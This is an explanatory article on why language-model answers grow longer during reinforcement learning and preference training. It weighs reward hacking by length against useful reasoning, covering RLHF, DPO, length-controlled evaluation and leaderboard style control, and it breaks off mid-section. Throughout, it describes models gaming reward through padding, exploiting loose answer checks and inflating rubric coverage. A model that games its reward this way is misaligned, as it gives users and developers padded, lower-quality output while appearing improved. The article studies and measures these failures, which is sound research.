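# Response length growth in language model training: reward hacking or better reasoning?

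## When does a longer answer count as reward hacking?

After a language model's initial training on large amounts of text, developers use reinforcement learning to adjust it. The model writes answers, a procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In many such runs, the answers also grow longer. The extra text is sometimes padding that the scoring procedure happens to favour, and sometimes reasoning that leads to more correct results. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving the quality it stands for, so padding can count as reward hacking but useful reasoning does not. Several parts of the training process can make answers longer, and an increase in length alone does not show which one is responsible.

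### How training changes an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Response length is the number of tokens it writes for one prompt, including any chain of thought (the reasoning text before the final answer). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. One of these tokens is a marker that ends the response, so length depends on how probable that marker is at each position, as *Cliff* (2026), a paper on rewarding reasoning step by step, points out. Any change in training that makes the end marker less likely will lengthen responses, whatever the reason for it.

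The policy is the model under training, viewed as a rule for choosing the next token. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe the setting as a decision process in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward often arrives only when the answer is complete. In that case, a single number scores hundreds or thousands of tokens without showing which ones contributed to it, so a useless sentence in a good answer can receive the same credit as the step that solved the problem.

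The update uses the advantage, which is how much better or worse an answer scored than a baseline, rather than the raw reward. If answers to a prompt usually score 0.5, an answer that scores 0.8 has an advantage of +0.3, and training raises the probability of its tokens. An answer that scores 0.3 has an advantage of −0.2, and training lowers the probability of its tokens. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the main algorithms differ mostly in how they estimate the advantage and how they keep each update small. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains an additional network to predict the reward still to come from each position, which gives every token its own advantage. It also gives no further credit for changing a token's probability once the ratio of new to old leaves a narrow band, say 0.8 to 1.2. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) omits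 the additional network and calculates its baseline from the scores of several answers to the same prompt.

### Where the reward comes from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with comparisons. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. The researchers then fitted a reward model, a network that gives an answer a score meant to predict which answers people prefer. For each pair of answers the fitting minimises

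$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the answer people preferred, *y_l* the one they rejected, *r* the score, and σ a function that turns a difference in scores into a probability. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of being the preferred answer, and a lead of two points to 88%.

This formula leaves out the reasons for a preference. If people tended to pick the longer answer, a reward model can fit their choices better by giving longer answers higher scores. People may well favor longer answers. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, note that raters often find complex answers hard to evaluate and may take length as a sign of thoroughness.

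With the reward model in place, PPO trains the policy to maximise, on average,

$$r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability of the answer under the current policy, and π_ref is the same probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The constant β sets its strength. The penalty is used because a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's answers move away from those it was fitted to. But it applies to every kind of drift, not specifically to length, so training can still favor much longer answers if the reward model scores them highly enough to outweigh the penalty.

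Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the term, keeps the RLHF objective but gives a fixed positive reward if the answer is correct and zero otherwise. Lambert gives the example of summing all prime numbers below 20, where a short program extracts the number from a marked box in the response and compares it with 77. For code, the program runs the model's solution against a set of tests. Many RLVR runs also switch off the KL penalty, which removes one of the constraints that keep answers near their original length.

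A check of this kind contains no term for length. Length can still affect the score because developers cap the number of tokens, and an answer that reaches the cap before giving its result scores zero. If the check is badly written, longer answers can also be a form of reward hacking. For example, if the program searched the whole response for the number 77 instead of reading one marked result, a policy could raise its reward by writing down many numbers.

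### Proxy reward and true reward

In both settings, the model is trained on a proxy reward. The true reward is what the developers want, which nobody can compute directly. Wang and colleagues define the proxy gap as the true reward minus the proxy reward, and they count RLVR among the methods that have one, since a check on the final answer cannot detect guessed results or invented reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its main title with Lambert's book, likewise describes verifiable rewards as capturing only a narrow notion of quality.

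*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. A proxy reward is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. In the paper's example, the owner of a cleaning robot values the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen at one point each, but the robot's reward counts only the attic. Switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. The main theorem shows that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. Almost any reward for a language model is therefore hackable in principle, but whether a particular training run has hacked it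 still has to be settled.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of the starting policy. Reward hacking has occurred if optimising that proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. This definition fits length rather well. Among the answers of an untrained chat model, the longer ones may be more helpful on average, because the very short ones leave things out. A reward model that picks up this pattern is accurate on those answers, but training can push the policy to lengths where the pattern no longer holds. The true reward can even rise for a while and then fall as the proxy keeps climbing. This is called over-optimisation, and both Lambert and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* connect it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good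 measure once it becomes a target.

Both formal definitions require the true reward to fall. Padding that leaves an answer just as correct meets this requirement if the true reward also accounts for the reader's time and the operator's token costs, which usually matter too. The broader definition of reward hacking requires only that quality fail to rise, so it covers such padding without the need to measure the value of the reader's time.

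### Three explanations of rising length

Length can grow during training for three different reasons:

1. The reward pays for length. Of two equally good answers, the longer one scores higher.
2. The training objective pushes length up, although the reward does not depend on it.
3. The extra tokens do useful work, and the reward rises because the answers are better.

A longer answer is reward hacking in the strict sense only when the reward favors length itself, because the extra text then raises the proxy without a matching rise in quality. Wang and colleagues say that the most common form of reward hacking is exploiting writing style, above all length, and they attribute a large part of the measured gains of standard RLHF to it. The remedy is to fix the reward, either with better comparisons or with a score that corrects for length.

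Answers can also grow longer because of how the training loss is calculated. Many implementations divide each answer's loss by its number of tokens. As *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, a token in a long wrong answer then receives a weaker correction than a token in a short one, so wrong answers tend to get longer. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones, so the net effect depends on how often the model is right. The policy earns no reward for the added length, so this growth is not reward hacking, and fixing it means changing the loss rather than the reward. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on failed training runs, also treats the loss's length bias separately from failures caused by the reward.

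When the extra tokens help the model reach a better answer, the proxy and the true reward rise together, so the added length is not reward hacking. For example, the model may check a result by substituting it back into the problem, or abandon a method that isn't working and try another. Lambert contrasts reasoning models, whose answers grew longer as performance improved, with early RLHF, where longer answers brought only marginal gains in preference rankings. *Cliff* derives that GRPO with a pure correctness reward lengthens answers only when the correct answers in a group are longer than the incorrect ones, and concludes that length offers nothing to hack. But this condition is a correlation, and correct answers can be longer than incorrect ones even if some of the extra tokens did not help.

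More than one of these explanations can apply to the same training run. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a final reinforcement learning stage in which mathematics and code problems earned rule-based rewards for correctness, while general prompts earned scores from reward models. The developers matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the helpfulness model's training data. They also used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because they had found that more steps could lead to reward hacking. Without such precautions, and with a loss that divides by length, a similar recipe could produce useful checking on mathematics problems, padding on general prompts, and length drift in wrong answers. All three would raise the average length, so that average alone could not distinguish them.

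### Two runs with the same curves

An invented example shows how little we can learn from that line. Two teams train copies of the same model on arithmetic word problems, each using its own learned reward model, which scores answers from 0 to 1. In both runs, the average answer grows from 400 to 800 tokens and the average reward rises from 0.50 to 0.70, at the same pace.

In the padding run, the model learns to restate the question, explain what the units mean and repeat its result in a closing paragraph. Its reward model adds 0.05 for every 100 tokens, whether or not the result is right. In the checking run, the model redoes each calculation and corrects its mistakes. Its reward model gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of length.

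| Measurement | Padding run | Checking run |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, start and end | 400 → 800 tokens | 400 → 800 tokens |
| Average reward, start and end | 0.50 → 0.70 | 0.50 → 0.70 |
| Correct answers per 100, start and end | 50 → 50 | 50 → 70 |
| Reward of the starting model's answers after someone inserts 400 tokens of filler | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Correct answers per 100 at the end, with the added text removed | 50 | 50 |

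A training dashboard displays the first two rows, which are identical for both runs. A plot of reward against length would also look the same for both. Finding that longer answers get more reward within each run would not distinguish them either, because the padding run rewards length itself, while longer answers in the checking run can get more reward because those that include a second calculation are more often right.

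Grading the final answers against a key separates the two runs because it measures something closer to the true reward. However, it can show a real improvement without showing whether the longer text produced it. For example, a third team might find that correct answers had risen from 50 to 70 while the model had both become better at arithmetic and started padding its answers.

The last two rows address that gap by changing the text and observing the result. One test inserts filler, and if the score rises, the reward favors length. The other removes the added text and asks for the answer at once to see whether the extra tokens helped. If correct answers drop from 70 to 50, the second calculation was responsible for the difference. Neither test would directly detect pressure toward length from the training objective. If filler didn't raise the score and removing the added text didn't reduce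 correct answers, the team would have reason to suspect the loss and could repeat the run without the division by length.

Reward hacking through length is easier to identify in arithmetic, where answers can be checked against a key, than in letters of advice or summaries, which have no key. The usual substitute is a new panel of human raters, but they may share the preference for length that the reward model learned.

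## How much of RLHF's measured gain came from longer answers?

Papers on RLHF in the early 2020s tended to report both that the trained model won more comparisons against the model it started from and that its answers were longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried to work out how much of the first result depended on the second. Their experiments used a small model that is now several generations old, so they do not describe current systems, but later work still relies on them. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper on shortening the output of vision-language models, calls them the cleanest precedent for a quality gain that turns out to be mostly a gain in length.

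Researchers can measure RLHF's gains by the rise in the reward model's score or by the share of comparisons that the trained model wins. Length explains much of the rise in score, but its contribution to the win rate is harder to determine.

### The training runs

Singhal and colleagues started from LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, after supervised fine-tuning had taught it to follow instructions. For each of three preference datasets, they trained a reward model and then trained the policy against it with PPO. In WebGPT, human raters chose between two long answers to a general question. Stack contains technical questions from the Stack Exchange websites, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both answers, one of them under an instruction such as to be unhelpful, and that answer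 is labeled as the worse of the two.

The researchers sampled answers to 500 held-out prompts per dataset and had twelve simulated annotators, rather than human raters, compare them in pairs. The annotators were OpenAI models, including GPT-4, with different prompts. A win rate of 58% against the starting model means these annotators chose the trained model's answer in 58% of the pairs.

PPO raised the average answer length on all three datasets, from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

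### The reward gain, bucket by bucket

To see how much of the reward gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each bucket.

The non-length reward gain, called weighted reward gain, is the gain that remains when answers of similar length are compared. Subtracting the starting model's average reward from the trained model's gives a difference for each length bucket. Weighted reward gain is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers from both models in each bucket. Dividing it by the total reward gain gives its share.

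Suppose, as an invented case, that each model writes 100 answers and that they fall into three buckets.

| Bucket | Starting model | Trained model | Gain within the bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–59 tokens | 60 answers, average reward 0.0 | 10 answers, average reward 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 60–79 tokens | 30 answers, average reward 0.5 | 30 answers, average reward 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 80–99 tokens | 10 answers, average reward 1.0 | 60 answers, average reward 1.0 | 0.0 |

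The overall average rises from 0.25 to 0.80, a gain of 0.55. The buckets hold 70, 60 and 70 answers, so the non-length reward gain is (70 × 0.2 + 60 × 0.1 + 70 × 0.0) / 200 = 0.10, or 18% of the total. The other 82% came from answers moving from the short bucket to the long one.

The real runs gave these figures:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gain from PPO | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
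| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share of the gain | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, PPO raised the reward almost entirely by making answers longer. A second set of runs, with the KL penalty three times as strong, supports this reading. The stronger penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point and removed most of the growth in length. The total reward gain fell from 0.82 to 0.20, while the part not due to length hardly changed, going from 0.02 to 0.03.

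The 53.4% figure for Stack is hard to interpret because answers were already close to the length limit before PPO began, which left the policy little room to increase its reward by writing more. Singhal and colleagues also think that technical questions require something that length alone can't provide. Their data don't show how much each factor contributed to the figure.

A longer answer may also score higher because it covers something the shorter one left out, and the bucket calculation attributes that gain to length as well. The calculation shows only where the increase in the reward model's score came from, so judging whether the answers improved requires the win rates.

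### A reward for length alone

For the next experiment Singhal and colleagues dropped the reward model altogether and ran PPO on a reward that depends only on the number of tokens:

$$R^*(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{N}-1\right|$$

Here *N* is the target length, which the researchers set to 156 tokens on WebGPT, 200 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. With a target of 156, an answer of 156 tokens gets a reward of 1, and an answer of 78 or 234 tokens gets 0.5. They kept the usual KL penalty in all but one variant. For a comparison without any training, they also drew eight answers per prompt from the starting model and kept the longest.

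The table gives the average length of the answers under each method and their win rate against the starting model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Ordinary PPO with the reward model | 230 tokens, 58% | 257 tokens, 58% | 94 tokens, 63% |
| PPO for length alone | 118 tokens, 56% | 252 tokens, 59% | 98 tokens, 64% |
| PPO for length alone, no KL penalty | 167 tokens, 53% | 248 tokens, 58% | 163 tokens, 51% |
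| Longest of eight samples | 141 tokens, 48% | 249 tokens, 57% | 117 tokens, 52% |

A reward based only on length, which does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of preferences. With 500 pairs, chance can shift a win rate by about four points either way, so the gaps of one or two points between the second and third rows are too small to distinguish from chance. In direct comparisons with ordinary PPO, the length-only policy won 48% of the pairs on both WebGPT and RLCD, which is close to even. On Stack it won only 43%, a significant loss. There the ordinary PPO policy had learned something besides length from the reward model, as expected from the bucket calculation.

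But the win rates do not rise with length. On RLCD, the two shortest sets of answers, at 94 and 98 tokens, won 63% and 64%, while the two longest, at 117 and 163 tokens, won 52% and 51%. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight samples raised the average to 141 tokens but won only 48%, while the length-only policy won 56% with an average of 118 tokens. If the simulated annotators had just favoured longer text, the longer answers would have won more often. Training for length must have changed something about the answers besides their length.

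Singhal and colleagues suggest that PPO may improve the writing even when the reward depends only on length. One possible reason is that the formula penalises answers for overshooting the target length as well as for falling short, so it discourages very short answers without encouraging rambling. Choosing the longest of eight samples favours rambling, because the longest is often one in which the model failed to stop. The KL penalty also seems to have mattered, since the gain on RLCD nearly disappeared without it.

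The length-only runs therefore support a narrower conclusion than later papers tend to draw from them. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* puts its account under a heading that says length explains most of the apparent gain. That is accurate for the reward on WebGPT and RLCD. For the win rates, the runs show that the reward model added little to what a crude length target could achieve, but not that the extra words caused the wins.

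### Why the reward models favoured length

Part of the explanation is in the preference data. Always choosing the longer answer as the preferred one is correct for 55.7% of the pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD, which are modest imbalances. Singhal and colleagues also measured the correlation between length and reward within sets of eight generated answers, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that reward rises in a straight line with length. The averages were 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. The imbalance can't fully explain these correlations, because WebGPT had the smallest imbalance but the strongest correlation.

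The researchers then looked at which pairs the reward models learned. They trained for several passes through the data and recorded how far the model scored the preferred answer above the rejected one in each pair. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero throughout, which means that the model never learned to tell the preferred answer from the rejected one. In the "easy" pairs, which the model came to rank correctly and with confidence, the preferred answer was overwhelmingly the longer one. In most of the pairs that it confidently ranked wrong, the preferred answer was the shorter one, so in both cases the model was favoring the longer answer.

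Length was thus one of the few patterns these reward models could learn from noisy data. Their accuracy on held-out pairs supports this. The WebGPT model picked the preferred answer 61.5% of the time, six points better than always choosing the longer one. The Stack and RLCD models reached 70% and 80%, beating that rule by wider margins. Wang and colleagues call traits like verbosity "survivor features" because they remain in the reward after fitting has lost most of what people cared about.

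A larger reward model, built on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, was only slightly more accurate. Singhal and colleagues saw a bigger difference when they trained a reward model on judgments of harmlessness. Its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO against it did not lengthen the answers. A short refusal is often the most harmless reply. The result also shows that PPO in this setup optimized for whatever the reward model had learned from the preferences, and had no general tendency to lengthen answers.

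### What happened when the researchers balanced the data

Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs from the preference data so that longer answers no longer won more often than shorter ones. They grouped the pairs by difference in length, in steps of ten tokens. For example, if the preferred answer was 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it was 20 tokens shorter, they dropped pairs with the longer preferred answer until the numbers matched. Then they fitted new reward models to the remaining pairs.

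On Stack, this reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.55 to −0.09. The reward model's accuracy also fell, from 70% to 61.9%, but stayed well above chance. PPO against the balanced model produced shorter answers than the starting model did, and the simulated annotators preferred them to ordinary PPO's answers in 57% of pairs. So at least some of the length that ordinary PPO added on Stack was useless. The samples in the paper's appendix fit with this, since several of the answers after PPO hit the length limit and break off mid-sentence.

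On WebGPT the correlation also vanished, at −0.13, but accuracy dropped to 52.6%, barely better than chance. Without length, the model had very little left to predict from. The researchers did not train a policy with it.

On RLCD, the reward model's accuracy stayed respectable at 73.1%, but its correlation with length only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. PPO still lengthened the answers, from 59 to 82 tokens, and they won only 44% of comparisons with answers from ordinary PPO. Equal numbers of longer and shorter preferred answers evidently do not stop a reward model from giving longer answers higher scores. Other features of the preferred answers may have correlated with length, and the model could learn to reward length through those.

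The researchers had more even success with adding pairs that ranked an answer to the right question, even one that people had rejected, above a good answer to a different question. This trains the reward model to put relevance above style. Correlations with length fell to between 0.35 and 0.43 with no loss of accuracy, and on Stack the resulting policy won 58% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. But its answers there were as long as before, at 256 tokens, and on RLCD the same method gave longer answers (112 tokens) that lost to ordinary PPO. Deleting the "easy" pairs was worse overall, since the reward model became less accurate and still favoured longer answers.

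### What it cost to restrain PPO

Singhal and colleagues also tried four ways to limit answer length during PPO without changing the reward models: strengthening the KL penalty, deducting reward for length, skipping the update for any answer over a length threshold, and rescaling the reward by its recent average and spread to limit how much any batch could change the policy. With the length deduction, reward did not rise on WebGPT or Stack, and skipping long answers failed on Stack and RLCD. In every run that trained successfully, answers still grew longer than the starting model's, and the reward was lower than under ordinary PPO.

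The clearest evidence comes from the WebGPT runs, where rescaling the reward kept the average answer at 128 tokens instead of 230 and lowered the final reward from 0.25 to −0.05. Simulated annotators still chose the shorter answers in 49% of pairs. Skipping long answers gave similar results, with an average of 127 tokens and the shorter answers chosen in 48% of pairs. So the last hundred tokens of ordinary PPO raised the reward by about 0.3, but the annotators didn't measurably prefer the longer answers, even though they tend to like long ones. If their choices are a fair stand-in for quality, this is reward hacking.

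The reward model may not have rewarded padding. During training on WebGPT, answers were cut off at 156 tokens, but the evaluation allowed 256. The finished policy averaged 230 tokens, longer than any answer scored during PPO. Most likely, answers without an ending scored well under the training cap, so the policy became unlikely to produce the end-of-sequence token, and its answers continued past 156 tokens once the cap was raised.

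On RLCD, by contrast, every measure that trained successfully lost to ordinary PPO, with win rates of 41% to 44%. The stronger KL penalty had a win rate of 43% even though its answers were slightly longer, at 97 tokens against 94, so shorter answers can't explain its loss. As judged by the simulated annotators, PPO had made some real improvement on this dataset, and restraining it lost part of that improvement.

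### The same growth without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It fits no separate reward model, and the policy writes no new answers during training. In place of the reward model's score, the loss uses the quantity

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

which is large when the policy gives an answer a much higher probability than the starting model did. Training raises this "implicit reward" for preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The constant β has the same role as in RLHF, and a smaller value lets the policy move further.

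In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found about as much exploitation of length in DPO as in ordinary RLHF, even though DPO has no fixed scoring model for the policy to exploit with each new answer. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on human judgments of Anthropic dialogues and of Reddit post summaries. The preferred answers in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for the dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 for the summaries. The trained models wrote answers about twice as long as either kind, and a smaller β made them longer still. Singhal and colleagues had also seen answers grow longer in a brief test of DPO on their own datasets, from an average of 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

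To find out where the growth came from, Park and colleagues calculated the implicit reward for answers in the training data and for answers the trained policy had written. Length had little or no relation to the implicit reward in the first set, but explained between 30% and 46% of its variation in the second. They conclude that the bias appears when the policy moves beyond the lengths in its training data, much as a separate reward model fails on answers unlike those people judged.

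But some of that relation is built into the formula. The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum with one term per token. When a policy samples its own text, it tends to pick tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the starting model did, so each extra token adds a little to the total on average. Longer answers would therefore tend to get more implicit reward even if people's preferences had nothing to do with length. So although the doubling of the answers is solid evidence of a problem, the 30% to 46% figure is weaker evidence about its cause.

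The paper's remedy subtracts a fixed amount α per token from the reward that DPO is meant to maximise. In the loss, this adds α times the difference in length between the preferred and the rejected answer. A pair then changes the policy less if the preferred answer is longer, and more if it is shorter. When GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the preferred answers from the dataset, the corrected models had about the same win rates as ordinary DPO at the same β, with much shorter answers. Ordinary DPO can also produce short answers if β is high enough to keep the policy close to the reference model. At matched average lengths, the corrected models did better than these high-β models by close to 20% on the dialogues and 15% on the summaries.

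On the dialogues, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of its answers in the first tenth of a pass through the data, and its win rate peaked at that point. After that, only length and distance from the starting model kept rising. The corrected run improved steadily for two passes and finished ahead, with answers about half as long. Park and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO learns the easy feature, length, first and then fails to learn the harder ones. They tested one size of model on two fairly small datasets, so it remains unclear how the effect changes with scale.

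### Runs from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments reproduce the growth in length more often than they measure how much of the gain came from it. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), ordinary PPO pushed answers towards the model's maximum generation length. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version with a rescaled reward gained at least as much in chat quality with answers of 1,178 tokens, so most of the added text was unnecessary.

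*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) found that answers grew longer when the reward was frozen before the policy trained. Its method learns the reward from example answers instead of comparisons, and can keep updating it while the policy trains. With the frozen reward, the lengths of the policy's answers drifted away from those of the examples, and the reward eventually ranked the policy's answers above the examples. At the end of training, the gap between the two length distributions was 0.46 to 0.48 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.07 to 0.09 when the reward kept updating. Standard RLHF also freezes its reward model before PPO begins, which gives the policy time to learn what the reward model overvalues.

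Besides learned reward models, some developers now use a language model to grade each answer against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain or avoid. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers nearly tripled in length during training, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers satisfied more of the items that require something to be present, but length had essentially no relation to satisfying items that require something to be absent. This is expected, since an answer that mentions more things will include more of what the rubric asks for, but each additional claim can also be false. The paper does not claim that the rubrics caused the growth.

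*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports similar growth in answer length on PRBench, a set of professional questions in law and finance. The average answer grew from about 1,900 tokens in law and 2,400 in finance to about 4,900, whichever model did the grading. These runs had no effective KL penalty. The paper states that its observations cannot distinguish useful elaboration from exploitation of the reward. A legal answer may well need to be long, and nobody tested the answers with the added text removed.

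Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against a recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. Without a length penalty, the trained model's answers averaged 204 tokens. Its accuracy on factual questions stayed at the starting model's level, so there was no gain in knowledge for length to explain. *One Bias After Another* (2026) still found correlations of roughly 0.27 to 0.37 between length and score in newer reward models. The shares that Singhal and colleagues calculated are specific to their three datasets and their reward models, and are not reliable estimates for a current system.

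### Were longer answers what people wanted?

The gain from longer answers counts as reward hacking only if the reward model overvalued the extra length. Singhal and colleagues note that raters may legitimately prefer longer, more informative answers, and that their length-only experiment does not prove the preference judgments wrong. They also warn that humans and models like GPT-4 may both be biased towards longer output in the settings they studied. Since GPT-4 was among their simulated annotators, part of the win rate may reflect a bias towards length rather than better answers.

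Language models used as judges also tend to rank longer answers higher. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of language models grading medical answers, found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher, and up to about three places higher in longer consultations. The study compared answers to the same question graded by the same judge, and adjusted for which model wrote each answer. It did not control for content, so some of the longer answers may have deserved their higher rank.

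Human preferences for longer answers look milder and less uniform. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses data in which the answers people chose averaged 956 characters and the ones they rejected averaged 940. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, found that human annotators favoured the longer of two answers when the gap was moderate but tended to prefer the shorter one when the gap was very large. GPT-4o also favoured the longer answer at moderate gaps, but the paper reports no reversal for it at very large ones. A reward model that learned from moderate gaps to favour longer answers, and then trained a policy to double its answer length, would be rewarding length where people no longer prefer it.

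The most careful attempt to separate length from quality is *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which practising lawyers compared pieces of legal work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three quality levels set through the prompt. The lawyers preferred the higher-level piece in 66.9% of pairs, but that piece was usually also longer. The researchers then regenerated the weaker piece until it was the longer of the two, and had lawyers judge 300 of these reversed pairs. About 66% of the original preference beyond chance was associated with length. This estimate assumes that being longer helps the better piece exactly as much as being shorter hurts it.

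Yang and colleagues decline to call this a bias. Good legal work covers exceptions and details, which take up space, so a lawyer who tends to prefer the longer memo may be using length as a reasonable sign of care. Length-corrected win rates, which try to remove judges' preference for length from the score, face the same problem. If thorough answers have to be long, the correction will also remove some credit for thoroughness.

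## What can a comparison at equal length show?

A judge that favors long answers will overrate a model that writes them. The usual correction estimates how the model would have done if its answers had been as long as its rival's. Training papers now often lead with the corrected figure. For example, *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) reports that its preference-training method raised an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's length-controlled win rate from 22.92% to 51.66%. Correcting for length is appropriate when length only sways the judge, but it removes a real improvement when the model reaches the right answer by writing more.

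### How the correction works

AlpacaEval automatically tests chat models on 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction, and a judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked what the win rate would be if the two models' answers had the same length.

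They first fit a logistic regression, which adds up several terms and turns the sum into a probability:

$$P(m \text{ wins})=\sigma\Big((\theta_m-\theta_b)+\phi_m\tanh\Big(\frac{\text{len}(y_m)-\text{len}(y_b)}{s}\Big)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here *m* is the tested model, *b* is the baseline, and *y_m* and *y_b* are their answers to instruction *x*. The first term is the difference in general strength between the two models. The second term is the effect of length. It divides the length difference by *s*, the typical spread of such differences, then applies the tanh function, so that each further increase in the difference has a smaller effect. In the third term, γ_x is how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and the ψ values are how much that difficulty affects each model.

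Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each instruction once, using all the models on the leaderboard. They then fit the other terms separately for each model, so adding a model does not change the other models' scores. Finally, they set the length difference to zero, which removes the length term, and average the predicted probabilities over all 805 instructions.

In an invented example that leaves out the instruction term, a model has a strength term of 0.2 and a length coefficient φ of 0.8. If its answer is one unit of *s* longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61, and the predicted chance of winning is σ(0.81), or 69%. Setting the length term to zero lowers that chance to σ(0.2), or 55%. The correction therefore attributes 14 of the model's 19 percentage points above 50% to length.

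### What it changed

Dubois and colleagues asked the same models to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible, to see how easily length could change the score. The table gives each win rate in percent, before and after the correction.

| Model | Asked to be concise | Standard prompt | Asked for detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
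| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |

One added sentence in the prompt could move GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected win rate against its own standard answers by 41 points. Correcting for length reduces that range to about 10 points. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a model that tries to be as brief as possible will sometimes leave out something useful.

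The rankings also changed. An older GPT-4 version with short answers rose 20 places, while a Mistral model trained with DPO, whose answers were more than twice as long, fell eight. The largest losses were among open models trained with RLHF. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* treats a model's drop under this correction as a measure of how much of its score came from length instead of quality, which is fair only if the longer answers were no better.

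Dubois and colleagues checked the corrected ranking against Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The correction raised the rank correlation between the two leaderboards from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means identical order. The comparison covers 38 models, and the improvement falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The better match suggests that GPT-4 Turbo's judgments favored length more than the voters' did. It doesn't establish that the corrected score is free of length bias, because the voters may also favor long answers.

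### Leaderboards in 2026

In August 2024, LMSYS, which then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced a similar correction called "style control" (LMSYS, 2024). Arena ranks models with a Bradley–Terry regression, which gives each model a strength and predicts each vote from the difference between the two models' strengths. Style control adds four features to that regression: answer length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*). The length feature is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, so a 20-token gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

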